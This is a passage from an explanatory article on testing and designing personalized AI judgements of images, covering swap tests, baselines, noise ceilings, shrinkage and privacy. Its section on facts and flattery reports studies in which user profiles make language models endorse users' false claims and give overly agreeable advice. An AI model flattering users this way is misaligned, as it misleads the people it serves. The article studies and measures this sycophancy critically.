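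For emotion labels, the developer could replace Emi's prompt with that of someone who names each emotion about as often as she does. If the other prompt works equally well for Emi, her own prompt captures how often she names each emotion but not how she reacts to particular pictures.

With few-shot examples, the developer can keep the pictures and replace only the user's answers with another person's. Both people must have judged the same pictures, as the 30 participants in the study by Abe and colleagues did. This would not work with the Affection dataset, because two users who each labelled 864 of its 85,007 images would have only about nine in common if the images were assigned at random.

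In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to one example at a time. A record from the user's history may help just because it is a good example of the task, so they replace it with another user's record on similar content and credit the original only with what it adds beyond the replacement.

*PRIME* (2025) personalizes text predictions, and its performance fell even when the researchers replaced a user's profile with that of the most similar other user. This is stronger evidence of a personal gain than a drop after a random swap would be, although the most similar user available may still have written about different things.

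*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) includes what amounts to a swap test for aesthetics. The correlation was 0.20 to 0.40 when the researchers trained and tested a model on the same person's ratings, and usually equal or slightly lower when they tested it on another person's. A model that predicts a stranger's ratings almost as well as those of the person it was trained on has learned little that is personal, although the researchers conclude that taste does not transfer well between people.

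### Baselines for the user's habits and for general opinion

A predictor that always names a user's most frequent emotion does not use the picture. DeMasi and colleagues call this a personal baseline and call the improvement over it "user lift". They reviewed studies on inferring people's mood or stress from phones and other sensors, and found that about 77% did not include a comparison with a personal baseline.

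In their own experiments, models trained on one person's location data predicted whether that person was stressed or happy much better than making the same guess for everyone. But the average user lift was between −2.2 and 1.8 percentage points, and none of the lifts was statistically significant. The news task shows a similar effect, since guessing each user's most common category was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for guessing the most common category overall.

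A stricter baseline for pictures is the untuned model's probabilities, corrected for how often the user gives each answer, as described in the previous section. If Emi's tuned prompt does no better than this baseline, there is no evidence that it captures how she sees particular pictures.

The population mean is the average rating that other people gave the same picture. For labels, the equivalent is their majority answer. Comparing a system with this baseline shows whether it does more than predict general opinion. The average must leave out the user's own rating, which would make up a fifth of it if there were five raters. It also helps to adjust the average for the user's usual level, since some people rate everything a point lower.

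How much these baselines can explain depends on the judgement. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and then rate them again a week later. About half were told to follow their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
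|---|---|---|
| General opinion of the item | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| The person's usual level | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| The person's taste for particular items | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Changes between sittings and noise | 24.4% | 19.7% |

For faces, general opinion and the person's usual level could explain 55% of the variance, which leaves 26% for a system that models the person's particular taste. For abstract art, the figures are 29% and 47%.

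### Pictures where the user disagrees

The developer should also score the model on just the pictures where Emi disagreed with most other viewers. This rules out a gain that comes only from predicting the majority more accurately. The developer should still score the remaining pictures separately, as the example of Model C showed.

Scoring unusual people separately is also worthwhile, because low average error can hide a failure to personalize. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4 and three open models people's social media posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait, and often gave close to average answers for people at the extremes. Including the posts did not consistently improve the models' answers.

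### The noise ceiling for labels

Even a perfect predictor would sometimes be wrong about Emi, because she does not always repeat her own answers. Suppose she has a stable answer to each picture and gives it 80% of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among the other seven emotions. The probability that two sittings agree is

$$0.8^2 + 7\left(\frac{0.2}{7}\right)^2 \approx 0.65.$$

The best possible predictor always gives the user's stable answer and is right 80% of the time. The noise ceiling is therefore 80%, even though she gives the same answer twice only 65% of the time.

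The same 65% could have a different cause. Suppose she always repeats her answer for 30% of the pictures and is equally likely to choose either of two emotions for each of the rest. Her two sittings would agree on $0.3 + 0.7\times0.5 = 65\%$ of the pictures, but now the ceiling would also be 65%, because predictions for the remaining pictures would be right at most half the time on average. In general, if two sittings agree on a share $R$ of the pictures, the ceiling lies between $R$ and $\sqrt{R}$, here between 65% and 81%. To narrow this range, the developer would have to ask her more than twice.

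The ceiling is lower on the pictures where Emi disagrees with the majority, because some of those disagreements are slips. Return to the case where she gives her stable answer 80% of the time, and suppose that this answer matches the majority on 70% of pictures. She will then appear to dissent on

$$0.7\times0.2 + 0.3\times\left(1-\frac{0.2}{7}\right) \approx 43\%$$

of them. A perfect predictor would be right about $0.3\times0.8 = 24\%$ of all pictures within that group, or 56% of her apparent dissents.

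### Why a system can beat a person's second rating

For ratings, suppose Emi's true opinion of a photograph is $t$. She rates it $t+e_1$ at the first sitting and $t+e_2$ at the second, where the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A perfect predictor outputs $t$, so its mean absolute error against her first rating is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$. Her two ratings differ by $e_1-e_2$, which has variance $2\sigma^2$, so their mean absolute difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about $1.13\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is half a point, the perfect predictor misses her first rating by 0.40 points on average, and her own second rating misses it by 0.56.

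An imperfect system can also beat her second rating. If its estimate of $t$ has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\delta$, its total error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta^2}$, which is below $\sqrt{2}\sigma$ whenever $\delta < \sigma$.

Abe and colleagues' system came closer to people's original ratings than their own second ratings did. This could happen simply because the system's estimates were less noisy than a single human rating, so it does not show that the system predicts people's preferences better than they can themselves. The comparison also favoured the system because it learned from ratings collected in the same session as the test ratings, while people gave their second ratings later, when their mood or standards might have changed.

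Recommender-system researchers call the noise ceiling the "magic barrier". In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate film trailers several times, and only 35% always gave the same rating. They also show that the barrier varies between sittings. If the noise is the same for every picture, the root mean squared error of a perfect predictor on 45 pictures varies by about 10%. Two excellent systems could therefore swap ranks if the same person rated the same pictures again.

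The ceiling on a predictor's correlation with a person's ratings is the square root of that person's retest correlation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this standard result to judgements of images. If a person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.71, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.84 with either set.

### How consistent people are

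Published retest correlations for aesthetic ratings mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8. *Beautiful secrets* (2022), on whether a person's taste in images could replace a password, collects several, and *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* gives one for sound.

| What people rated | Average retest correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.80 | Leder and colleagues |
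| Liking of abstract art | 0.71 | Leder and colleagues |
| Real-world images | 0.71 | *Beautiful secrets* |
| Abstract images | 0.67 | *Beautiful secrets* |
| 50 images in two rounds | 0.60 (median) | *Beautiful secrets* |
| Liking of voices | 0.49 | *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* |

People agree with their own earlier ratings much more than with other people's. For abstract art, the average correlation between two people's ratings was about 0.2. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how dominant a face looked had a correlation of 0.62 when the same person repeated them, compared with 0.37 between people.

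Consistency also varies widely from person to person. Individual correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.90 for the set of 50 images and from −0.13 to 0.78 for voices. No system could predict the least consistent people well, so it makes sense to estimate a ceiling for each user. Some published averages may also be too high because they leave out inconsistent people. For example, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* excluded people whose retest correlation was below 0.5.

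Most retest figures for emotion come from ratings of the emotion shown. In *Facial Expressions Depicting Compassionate and Critical Emotions*, 20 students rated photographs of faces twice, four weeks apart. The correlations between the two ratings were 0.85 for compassionate faces, 0.77 for critical ones and 0.60 for neutral ones. In *Sensing Emotion in Voices*, the retest correlation was 0.82 for ratings of how positive or negative a sound was.

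*The French Affective Images of Climate Change (FAICC)* covers valence and arousal ratings of images, but its check that participants rate consistently is weak. Each participant rated one image twice, and the researchers found no significant change in the average. The average would also stay the same if half the participants raised their rating by two points and the other half lowered it by two.

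None of these studies asked people to choose among the eight Mikels emotions twice, so the ceiling for the emotion experiment is unknown. Categorical judgments can be less stable than the correlations suggest. In *Comparison Between the Likert Scale and the Visual Analog Scale*, people judged the results of cleft lip surgery in categories and repeated the task two weeks later. Their agreement with their own earlier answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was slight to fair.

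A developer can measure each user's consistency directly by having them judge some held-out pictures again after a week or two. With 50 pictures and 65% agreement, the standard error is nearly 7 percentage points, so the estimate is rough for one person but useful when averaged over many.

### Reading a set of results

In this invented example, two methods personalize a model for the same 40 users. The users choose among eight emotions and give the same answer 65% of the time when asked again.

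| Result on held-out pictures | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned prompt | 40% | 40% |
| Untuned prompt, corrected for the user's label frequencies | 45% | 45% |
| Prompt tuned on all users | 43% | 43% |
| Random other user's prompt | 38% | 42% |
| Prompt of a user with similar label frequencies | 46% | 44% |
| User's own prompt | 46% | 50% |
| Majority label of other viewers | 52% | 52% |
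| Where the user dissents: prompt tuned on all users | 20% | 20% |
| Where the user dissents: user's own prompt | 21% | 27% |
| Users who did better with their own prompt than with the similar user's | 21 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Method A scores 6 points higher than the untuned prompt, and its score falls by 8 points when users' prompts are swapped at random. A prompt tuned on all users achieves 3 of the 6 points, and a simple correction for label frequencies achieves 5. A similar user's prompt works as well as the user's own. Method A has therefore captured how often people name each emotion, but it shows almost no sign of having captured anything else about them.

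Method B has the same 8-point gap in the random swap, so that test does not distinguish the two methods. But with Method B, the user's own prompt beats a similar user's prompt by 6 points, the correction for label frequencies by 5, and the prompt tuned on all users by 7. On pictures where the user disagrees with the majority, it also beats the prompt tuned on all users by 7 points, and it loses no accuracy on the other pictures. Of the 40 users, 31 do better with their own prompt than with a similar user's. If the two prompts were equally good, a count that high would occur only about once in 3,000 times.

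Even so, the majority label of other viewers is slightly more accurate than Method B (52% versus 50%), although it is always wrong where the user dissents. Method B also has room to improve. The users repeat their own answers 65% of the time, so the noise ceiling is at least 65%.

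## Choosing between personal and consistent judgements

Suppose a personal prompt passes these tests, and the model now tells Emi that a photograph of a storm evokes fear and Ben that it evokes awe. Whether these answers are inconsistent depends on what should stay the same.

Agreement across users means a picture gets the same answer whoever asks. Repeatability means one user gets the same answer about the same picture each time. Fixed standards mean facts and rules stay the same for everyone, even where taste varies. If the photograph shows the coast of Norway, it does so for both Emi and Ben, and a competition's ban on edited pictures should apply whichever of them asks.

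Personalization is meant to give different people different answers, so it gives up agreement across users. It does not have to give up repeatability or fixed standards, so any loss of either is a side effect.

### How far to move from the average

A developer can give up some agreement across users without giving up all of it. Suppose Emi has rated a few photographs one point lower than other people did. Some of that gap is probably chance, so the best prediction for her next rating lies between her own average and everyone else's.

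Let $b$ again be the variance between people's usual levels and $w$ the variance of one person's ratings around their own level. If a user's $n$ ratings depart from the average by $d$, and the developer predicts a departure of $\lambda d$, the average squared error in estimating users' levels is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,b + \lambda^2\,\frac{w}{n}.$$

The first term is the cost of moving too little towards the user, and the second is the cost of trusting noisy ratings. Setting the derivative to zero gives

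$$\lambda = \frac{n}{n+k}, \qquad k = \frac{w}{b}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it shrinks the observed departure towards zero. With $k = 4$, the formula puts Emi 0.5 points below average after 4 ratings and 0.75 below after 12. A user who has rated nothing gets the average prediction.

A $k$ of about 4 is realistic. The iNews figures give 3.7 to 4.4, depending on whether the model allows for differences between posts. The variances that Leder and colleagues measured imply 4.6 for faces and 5.4 for abstract art.

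The same weighting works for labels. If 30% of people feel fear at pictures of storms, and a user has reported fear at six of eight such pictures, the estimate for that user with $k = 4$ is $(6 + 4\times0.3)/(8+4)$, or 60%.

The table compares three ways of using four ratings when $k = 4$, with both columns in multiples of $b$.

| Prediction | Variance between users' predictions | Average squared error |
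|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Shrunk halfway to the average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| User's own average at face value | 2 | 1 |

As the iNews calculation suggested, taking four ratings at face value is no more accurate than giving everyone a shared answer, and it also reduces agreement between users the most. With the best weight, the error falls by exactly as much as the variance between users rises, for any number of ratings.

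An organization may also value agreement for its own sake. If it treats each unit of variance between users as costing $c$ units of squared error, the best weight becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1+c}\cdot\frac{n}{n+k}.$$

At $c = 0$ this is ordinary shrinkage. At $c = 1$ the user gets half the usual adjustment, and as $c$ grows the prediction approaches a single shared answer. $k$ can be estimated from the data, but $c$ depends on what the judgement is for.

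### Whether one user gets the same answer twice

Shrinkage makes answers change over time. Emi's adjustment, for example, grows from 0.5 to 0.75 as she rates more pictures. This change is easier to defend than random variation because it reflects new evidence, and a developer who stores each version of her profile can reproduce an old answer.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured random variation in *Answering the persona, not the person* by giving GPT-5-mini 1,000 detailed personas taken from a European survey. The model answered 15 attitude questions three times for each persona, in separate calls. Two answers for the same persona and question matched 70.5% of the time, and all three matched 57.9% of the time. They did not test the model without a persona, so it is unclear whether the personas made its answers more or less stable.

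Some systems are much less stable. *PICon* (2026) describes a test in which simulated people answer basic questions about themselves, then answer them again in a new session. Average consistency was 0.92 for one system, 0.55 for Character.ai and 0.31 for another.

The wording around a persona also affects how consistent its answers are. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested small open models with 41 personas on multiple-choice questions, using 48 combinations of prompt format and temperature. Changing the question format caused more instability than changing the temperature. With the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, only 47% of the questions that a persona answered correctly at least once were answered correctly in every combination. A developer who wants repeatable judgements should keep both the wording and the temperature constant.

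A model can misjudge someone the same way every time, so consistent judgements don't guarantee a good fit. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real respondents and compared the models' answers with those people's own. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while a regression trained on human answers reached 0.44 using the same traits. The traits also accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the people's, so the models understated how much people with the same profile differ.

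### Facts and flattery

Keeping standards fixed requires separating taste from fact. The practical test in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) is whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer is better. Emi can be right that the storm is frightening while Ben is right that it is awe-inspiring. Factual errors fail the test, so if Emi wrongly calls the storm a tornado, the model should say so.

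Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model that has more information about a user has more it can use to flatter them. Sycophancy is hard to measure in subjective judgements, because agreeing with someone about their own feelings is usually correct.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users and tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the user's own profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

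Swapping in another user's profile made little difference, which shows that the harm came from the match between the profile and the message. But the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figures don't measure how often the harm occurs in ordinary use.

Results from real users are similar but less uniform. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students and had five models give personal advice with and without that history. Giving the models a summary of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

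The way a system stores a user's history can also increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found sycophancy rates up to 40% higher with memory systems than with the full conversation in the prompt. The memory systems tended to save a user's misconception and discard the correction that followed. A written profile of someone's taste could fail in the same way, by recording "thinks this is a tornado" as a preference.

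A model's factual answers can change even when the user hasn't stated a view. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, looked for questions that a model answered correctly without a user's history and incorrectly with it. They also had small models learn facts by questioning larger ones, and the small models' final answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model was personalized. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that adding a user profile lowered accuracy on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge by up to 4.3%.

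Wang, Wu and colleagues also report that sycophancy worsened by an average of 61.7% across 13 models, but that figure needs careful interpretation because one of their measures scores how far an answer drifts from a general one towards the user's preferences. Such drift is what the user asked for in a judgement of beauty, although it would be a fault in an answer to a factual question.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Across nine models, they found no systematic increase in sycophancy on factual questions when the prompt described the user. When people asked for personal advice, the personalized answers were more soothing, but a judging model picked them as more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of comparisons, where 50%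 would mean no difference. In debates the effect reversed, and the personalized answers were more open to the user's position 70% of the time.

Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers chose the profiles. Kelley and Riedl assigned personas at random, so the personas were seldom very relevant to the question. That resembles the condition in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no harm. This can't explain the whole conflict, because even random personas made models concede in debates.

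These experiments all used text. They make it likely that a user's profile can also distort a model's description of a picture, but nobody has measured by how much.

Several remedies look practical. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked models to consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. This nearly eliminated irrelevant references to the user, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100, but reduced sycophancy much less. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on a model's internal activity and used it to remove the influence of the user's history when that history seems to be corrupting a fact. Outsiders can't use this method on a closed model because they can't access its internal activity.

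For images, developers have a simpler but untested option. They could first ask the model what the picture shows, without giving it any information about the user, and then supply that description along with the profile when asking for the user's reaction. The model would then predict different emotions for Emi and Ben in response to the same facts.

### One answer, a personal answer or the whole spread

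There is a strong case for giving everyone the same answer when people need to compare results. Two photographers can see who scored higher, and an auditor can rerun the model and get the answers users got. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) showed that personalization makes auditing harder. In the study, 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini in their own accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of tests without an account but in only 35% of real users' sessions. Real users received all four possible answers to one medical question, although the researchers had picked questions on which the models already gave inconsistent answers.

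The case for a shared answer usually includes equal treatment, which can mean either the same answers for everyone or similar accuracy for everyone. In the example with five viewers, Ben and Emi got the same answers, but those answers were right twice as often for Ben. Personalizing the answers is meant to make accuracy similar across viewers by letting the answers differ.

Another objection to the shared answer arises when many people use the model. Sourati and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which people absorb a model's typical phrasing and views, then write text that reinforces them. If millions of people read that storms are awe-inspiring, fewer may describe them as frightening.

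Personal answers are easiest to justify for people whom the majority view misrepresents, but users do not always prefer them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred answers that drew on their personal memories in 38.7% of comparisons and answers without them in 41.9%. When the prompt encouraged more personalization, they preferred answers without memories in 49.3% of comparisons.

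The remaining option is to report how people's responses are divided, for example "about 70% of people feel awe at this and 30% feel fear". This needs no information about the user and doesn't hide the minority response, but Emi still has to work out which group she belongs to.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model presents all reasonable answers, so it would mention both awe and fear. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request, which is what per-user prompting attempts. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

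Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys better than individual users. If the model picks its answer at random, with a 70% chance of "awe" and a 30% chance of "fear", two answers to the same person match only 58% of the time. Reporting the percentages instead avoids this inconsistency. Training for the right proportions can also have side effects. When Jo fine-tuned a small model to match the answers of game-show survey respondents, the model lost much of its ability to write creatively.

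A compromise is to give one label with a measure of disagreement, like the confidence scores and reasons that Lu and colleagues trained their models to produce. Everyone sees the same output, and Emi at least learns that her reaction is a common alternative.

### Personalization within bounds

These options can operate at different levels of one system. *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three tiers of control, in which the law sets limits that nobody can change, the company adds its own restrictions, and users adjust the model within those limits.

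Later findings support having limits but make it harder to decide where to set them. Kelley and Riedl's results suggest that the limits should depend on the model's role, since the same profile made models more independent as advisers and less independent in debates. Wang, Wu and colleagues likewise treat the amount of personalization as something to set for each task.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar layered structure. The company sets the outer limits, businesses that build on the model adjust its behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further if the business allows. Kelley and Riedl cite the document when they argue that a helpful model must weigh what a user wants now against the user's long-term goals. OpenAI had to enforce a limit after release in April 2025, when it rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model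 sycophantic.

Product defaults matter as much as written principles. Sun and colleagues note that the major assistants extract users' traits and histories automatically, and that companies often turn such features on by default. Users may therefore receive personalized judgements without asking for them.

### Privacy

A profile that predicts someone's fears is sensitive, and a model can build one from harmless conversation. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people used a chatbot for everyday tasks and then rated the models' guesses about their politics. Of the participants, 71% rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's.

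The model may also reveal personal details from a user's profile. Wang, Wu and colleagues used profiles that included physical and mental health, and found that many models brought personal details into answers that didn't need them. Someone who asks about a photograph in front of colleagues may not want the reply to mention their anxiety. The researchers recommend collecting less data, telling users when a model is using it, and letting them opt out or delete it.

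With the best shrinkage weight, the squared error remaining in an estimate of a user's usual level after $n$ ratings is $b\,k/(n+k)$. If $k = 4$, the error falls to half its initial value after 4 ratings, a quarter after 12 and a tenth after 36, so hundreds of ratings add little. The developer can then store one number, such as "rates 0.75 points lower than average", and delete the ratings. Learning a user's particular tastes requires more data, and methods that merge models of similar users also require other people's ratings.

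### Unequal accuracy

Shrinkage is least accurate for the users who differ most from the average. Suppose $b = 1$ and $w = 4$, so that $k = 4$. For a user who truly differs from the average by $a$, the expected squared error is $(1-\lambda)^2a^2 + \lambda^2w/n$.

| User's true departure | Shared answer | After 4 ratings | After 12 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 point | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
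| 2 points | 4 | 1.25 | 0.44 |

Compared with giving everyone the shared answer, personalization slightly harms the perfectly average user but greatly helps the unusual user. After 12 ratings, the gap between them has shrunk from 4 to 0.25. The gap closes only for people who supply ratings, so if unusual users, who have the most to gain, give up after a few bad answers, the system will stay inaccurate for them.

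Profiles can also create inequalities beyond the stereotyping described earlier. Wang, Wu and colleagues asked models for advice on behalf of 50 invented people and checked which useful suggestions the models left out. Adding a profile reduced the share of useful suggestions that GPT-5.4 included from 87.4% to 34.2%. The omissions varied with the person's gender, age and physical health. Shorter lists may explain some of the drop, but length alone wouldn't explain this variation.

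Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another difference, which existed even without a profile. Models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% from those who seemed open to it. Developers who publish results should therefore report them for the worst-served users as well as the average.

### Three cases

Someone who wants a calming photograph for a bedroom wall has no reason to care whether a stranger would get the same suggestion. In the formula, $c$ is zero, and the developer should personalize as far as the evidence allows. Mistakes do little harm, because the user can reject a picture and the rejection improves the next prediction. The main risk is that the suggestions become too narrow, so the system should include some pictures that it would not have chosen based on the user's profile. It should still describe each picture's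 subject and price in the same way for everyone.

**Judging a competition.** Here $c$ is very large, because the organizers could not defend a result that depended on which of them ran the model. Every entry should be judged with the same model version, prompt and criteria, and averaging several runs would reduce random variation. A shared procedure need not copy the majority's taste. The organizers could decide in advance to favor a photograph that half of viewers love and half dislike over one that everybody finds acceptable, but they would need the spread of ratings.

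A panel of simulated judges with different personas could be used to obtain that spread, but it is likely to be less diverse than its list of personas suggests. Suchecki and Florès found that their models' answers to 15 questions varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real people.

Entrants may also ask a model whether their photograph could win. The answer depends on the judges, so the entrant's own taste should not affect it. A model that raises its estimate because Emi is proud of her picture is being sycophantic, even though beauty is subjective.

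**Moderating disturbing images.** Removing a disturbing image affects everyone, so the platform needs a shared rule that users can read and appeal against. The decision to blur an image can depend on the viewer, because it affects one viewer at a time.

The majority label is a poor guide to whether an image should be blurred. Suppose that failing to blur an image for a viewer it will distress is nine times as bad as blurring it for a viewer it won't. If $p$ is the probability of distress, blurring is better when $9p > 1-p$, that is, when $p$ is above 10%. An image that distresses 15% of people should therefore be blurred by default, even though 85% would call it harmless.

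Suppose a user has viewed four similar images without distress. With $k = 4$, the estimate for that user falls to $(0 + 4\times0.15)/(4+4) = 7.5\%$, and the platform could show the next one unblurred. It might still blur such images for children, however many they had seen.

Inferring these thresholds means keeping a record of what upsets people. An optional setting to blur injuries or deep water would be less precise, but users could decide how much to reveal and change the setting when the model misjudged them.
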